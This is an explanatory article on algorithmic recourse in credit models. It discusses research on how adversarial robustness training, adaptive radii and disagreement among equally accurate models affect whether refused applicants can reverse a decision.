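Even a correct refusal matters less if the applicant can act to reverse it. Recourse is a change a person can make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, such as paying off $3,000 of debt. Researchers usually measure the difficulty of recourse as the distance between the current record and the changed one. The validity of recourse is the share of proposed changes that would lead to approval.

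The same change in a record can come from a typing error or a real improvement. If one standard deviation of income is $40,000, a refusal that does not change under any shift within 0.3 standard deviations also does not change after a pay rise of up to $12,000.

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, tested the effect on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks at eight radii from 0 to 0.3, then used several methods to search for recourse. One followed the model's gradient, another sampled random points at growing distances from the record, and a third considered only records that resembled real ones.

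Recourse always required larger changes for the robust models, and the changes grew with the radius on all three datasets. Making the Adult networks deeper or wider left the difference about the same. The paper's theorems limit how much the size of the required changes can differ between models but don't prove that robust models require larger ones, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

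Validity fell as the radius grew, and averaged zero at radii above 0.2. In those cases the methods found no successful change, but one may still have existed, because each search had limited computation. For some models there may have been none, since a network that assigns every input to the same class, as some of Mądry and colleagues' did, may refuse everyone.

### Radii that adapt to each person

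A fixed radius sets the same protection target around every record, even when two people with different outcomes have very similar records. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, tested two methods that adjust to each record. Instance-adaptive training enlarges a record's radius after an attack on it fails and reduces the radius after an attack succeeds. Max-margin training pushes the decision boundary away from correctly classified records that lie too close to it, and uses the ordinary loss for misclassified records.

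They used the Adult dataset, a dataset of home-equity loans, and Give Me Some Credit, which covers 150,000 borrowers. On each, they compared instance-adaptive and max-margin training with ordinary training and with PGD at four fixed radii from 0.05 to 0.2, then searched for recourse for 1,000 refused people. Both adaptive methods led to easier recourse than fixed radii did, but only max-margin training nearly matched the ordinary network. Max-margin training also kept accuracy about the same, while instance-adaptive training lowered it about as much as a fixed radius between 0.05 and 0.1.

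The two studies' results are compatible. Krishna and colleagues tested only fixed radii, and Hardy and colleagues also found that recourse required larger changes under fixed radii. The setups differ too. Adult is the only dataset the studies share, Hardy and colleagues removed its categorical features, and their largest training radius was below the values at which Krishna and colleagues' average validity reached zero.

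Making recourse easier sacrifices some robustness. Networks trained at a fixed radius withstood attacks within that radius better than the adaptive ones did, but their robustness fell faster beyond it. Max-margin training left people about as far from the decision boundary as ordinary training did, yet it still improved robustness, which surprised Hardy and colleagues. If decisions survive retraining because of larger margins, max-margin training might do little for training stability, which the study did not measure.

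Hardy and colleagues also point out that easy recourse isn't always good. An applicant might win approval by closing an unused account, although this does nothing to help her repay. If she then defaults, both she and the bank are worse off. A robust model that ignores the closed account but responds to lower debt would make recourse harder but more useful. In a rough test of usefulness, recourse under the adaptive methods brought people closer to the records of those with favourable outcomes than fixed-radius recourse did.

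### Recourse that survives a change of model

Advice based on one model can fail if the bank has replaced that model by the time the applicant returns. Suppose one model would approve her if she raised her income by 0.5 standard deviations, and an equally accurate one would approve her if she cut her debts by 0.5 standard deviations. Satisfying both models takes both changes, a combined straight-line distance of 0.71. If she can manage a distance of at most 0.6, she can satisfy either model but not both.

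*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) presents a method that searches for a single change that works for a whole set of similarly accurate models. In each round, the method proposes a change within a budget, then gives more weight in the next round to the models whose scores remain least favourable. The table gives results for German Credit with a budget of 2, measured as straight-line distance in standardized features.

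| Requirement | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| A change works for one model, on average | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Every model has some change that works | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| One change works for every model | 57.2% | 53.4% |

For the trees, each model separately nearly always offered recourse, but only about half of people had a single change that satisfied every model. Raising the budget to 3 increased that share to 90.9%. Jabbari's method found a common change for nearly everyone who had one, so the difficulty came from disagreement between the models, not the search.

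Changes that worked on known models didn't always work on new ones. For German Credit with a budget of 3, the method found changes that satisfied all 12 neural networks in the set for 94% of people, but the same changes satisfied all 50 new networks for only 20%. Satisfying 50 models is much harder than satisfying the bank's next one, so the 20% figure overstates the risk to an applicant whose bank replaces its model once.

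The burden also differed between groups. On Give Me Some Credit, with 12 trees and a budget of 1, people under 40 succeeded less often than older people. The gap averaged 6.7 percentage points for a single tree, but it was 29.5 points when one change had to satisfy all 12. Larger budgets didn't always narrow such gaps. With linear models on COMPAS, the gap between men and women grew from 7.0 to 16.5 points when the budget doubled. Many of these estimates have wide margins of error.

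None of Jabbari's models were adversarially trained. Black and Fredrikson's results suggest that a robust method can make retrained models disagree more. If the same method also increases how much an applicant must change to reverse a refusal, the applicant could face both problems.

### Stable errors

Suppose that under one method, a bank's retrained models all refuse 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants and split evenly on each of another 10, so a model wrongly refuses 15 on average. Under a second method, the models all refuse the same 25 and approve the rest. The second method has perfect training stability, but it wrongly refuses more people and leaves them no chance of a different answer from the next model.

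A bank that adopts a method because it makes decisions more stable should also report, for each group, how many creditworthy people every one of its retrained models rejects. For those people, it should report how difficult it would be to make the changes recommended for approval, and how often those changes still lead to approval after the model is retrained.
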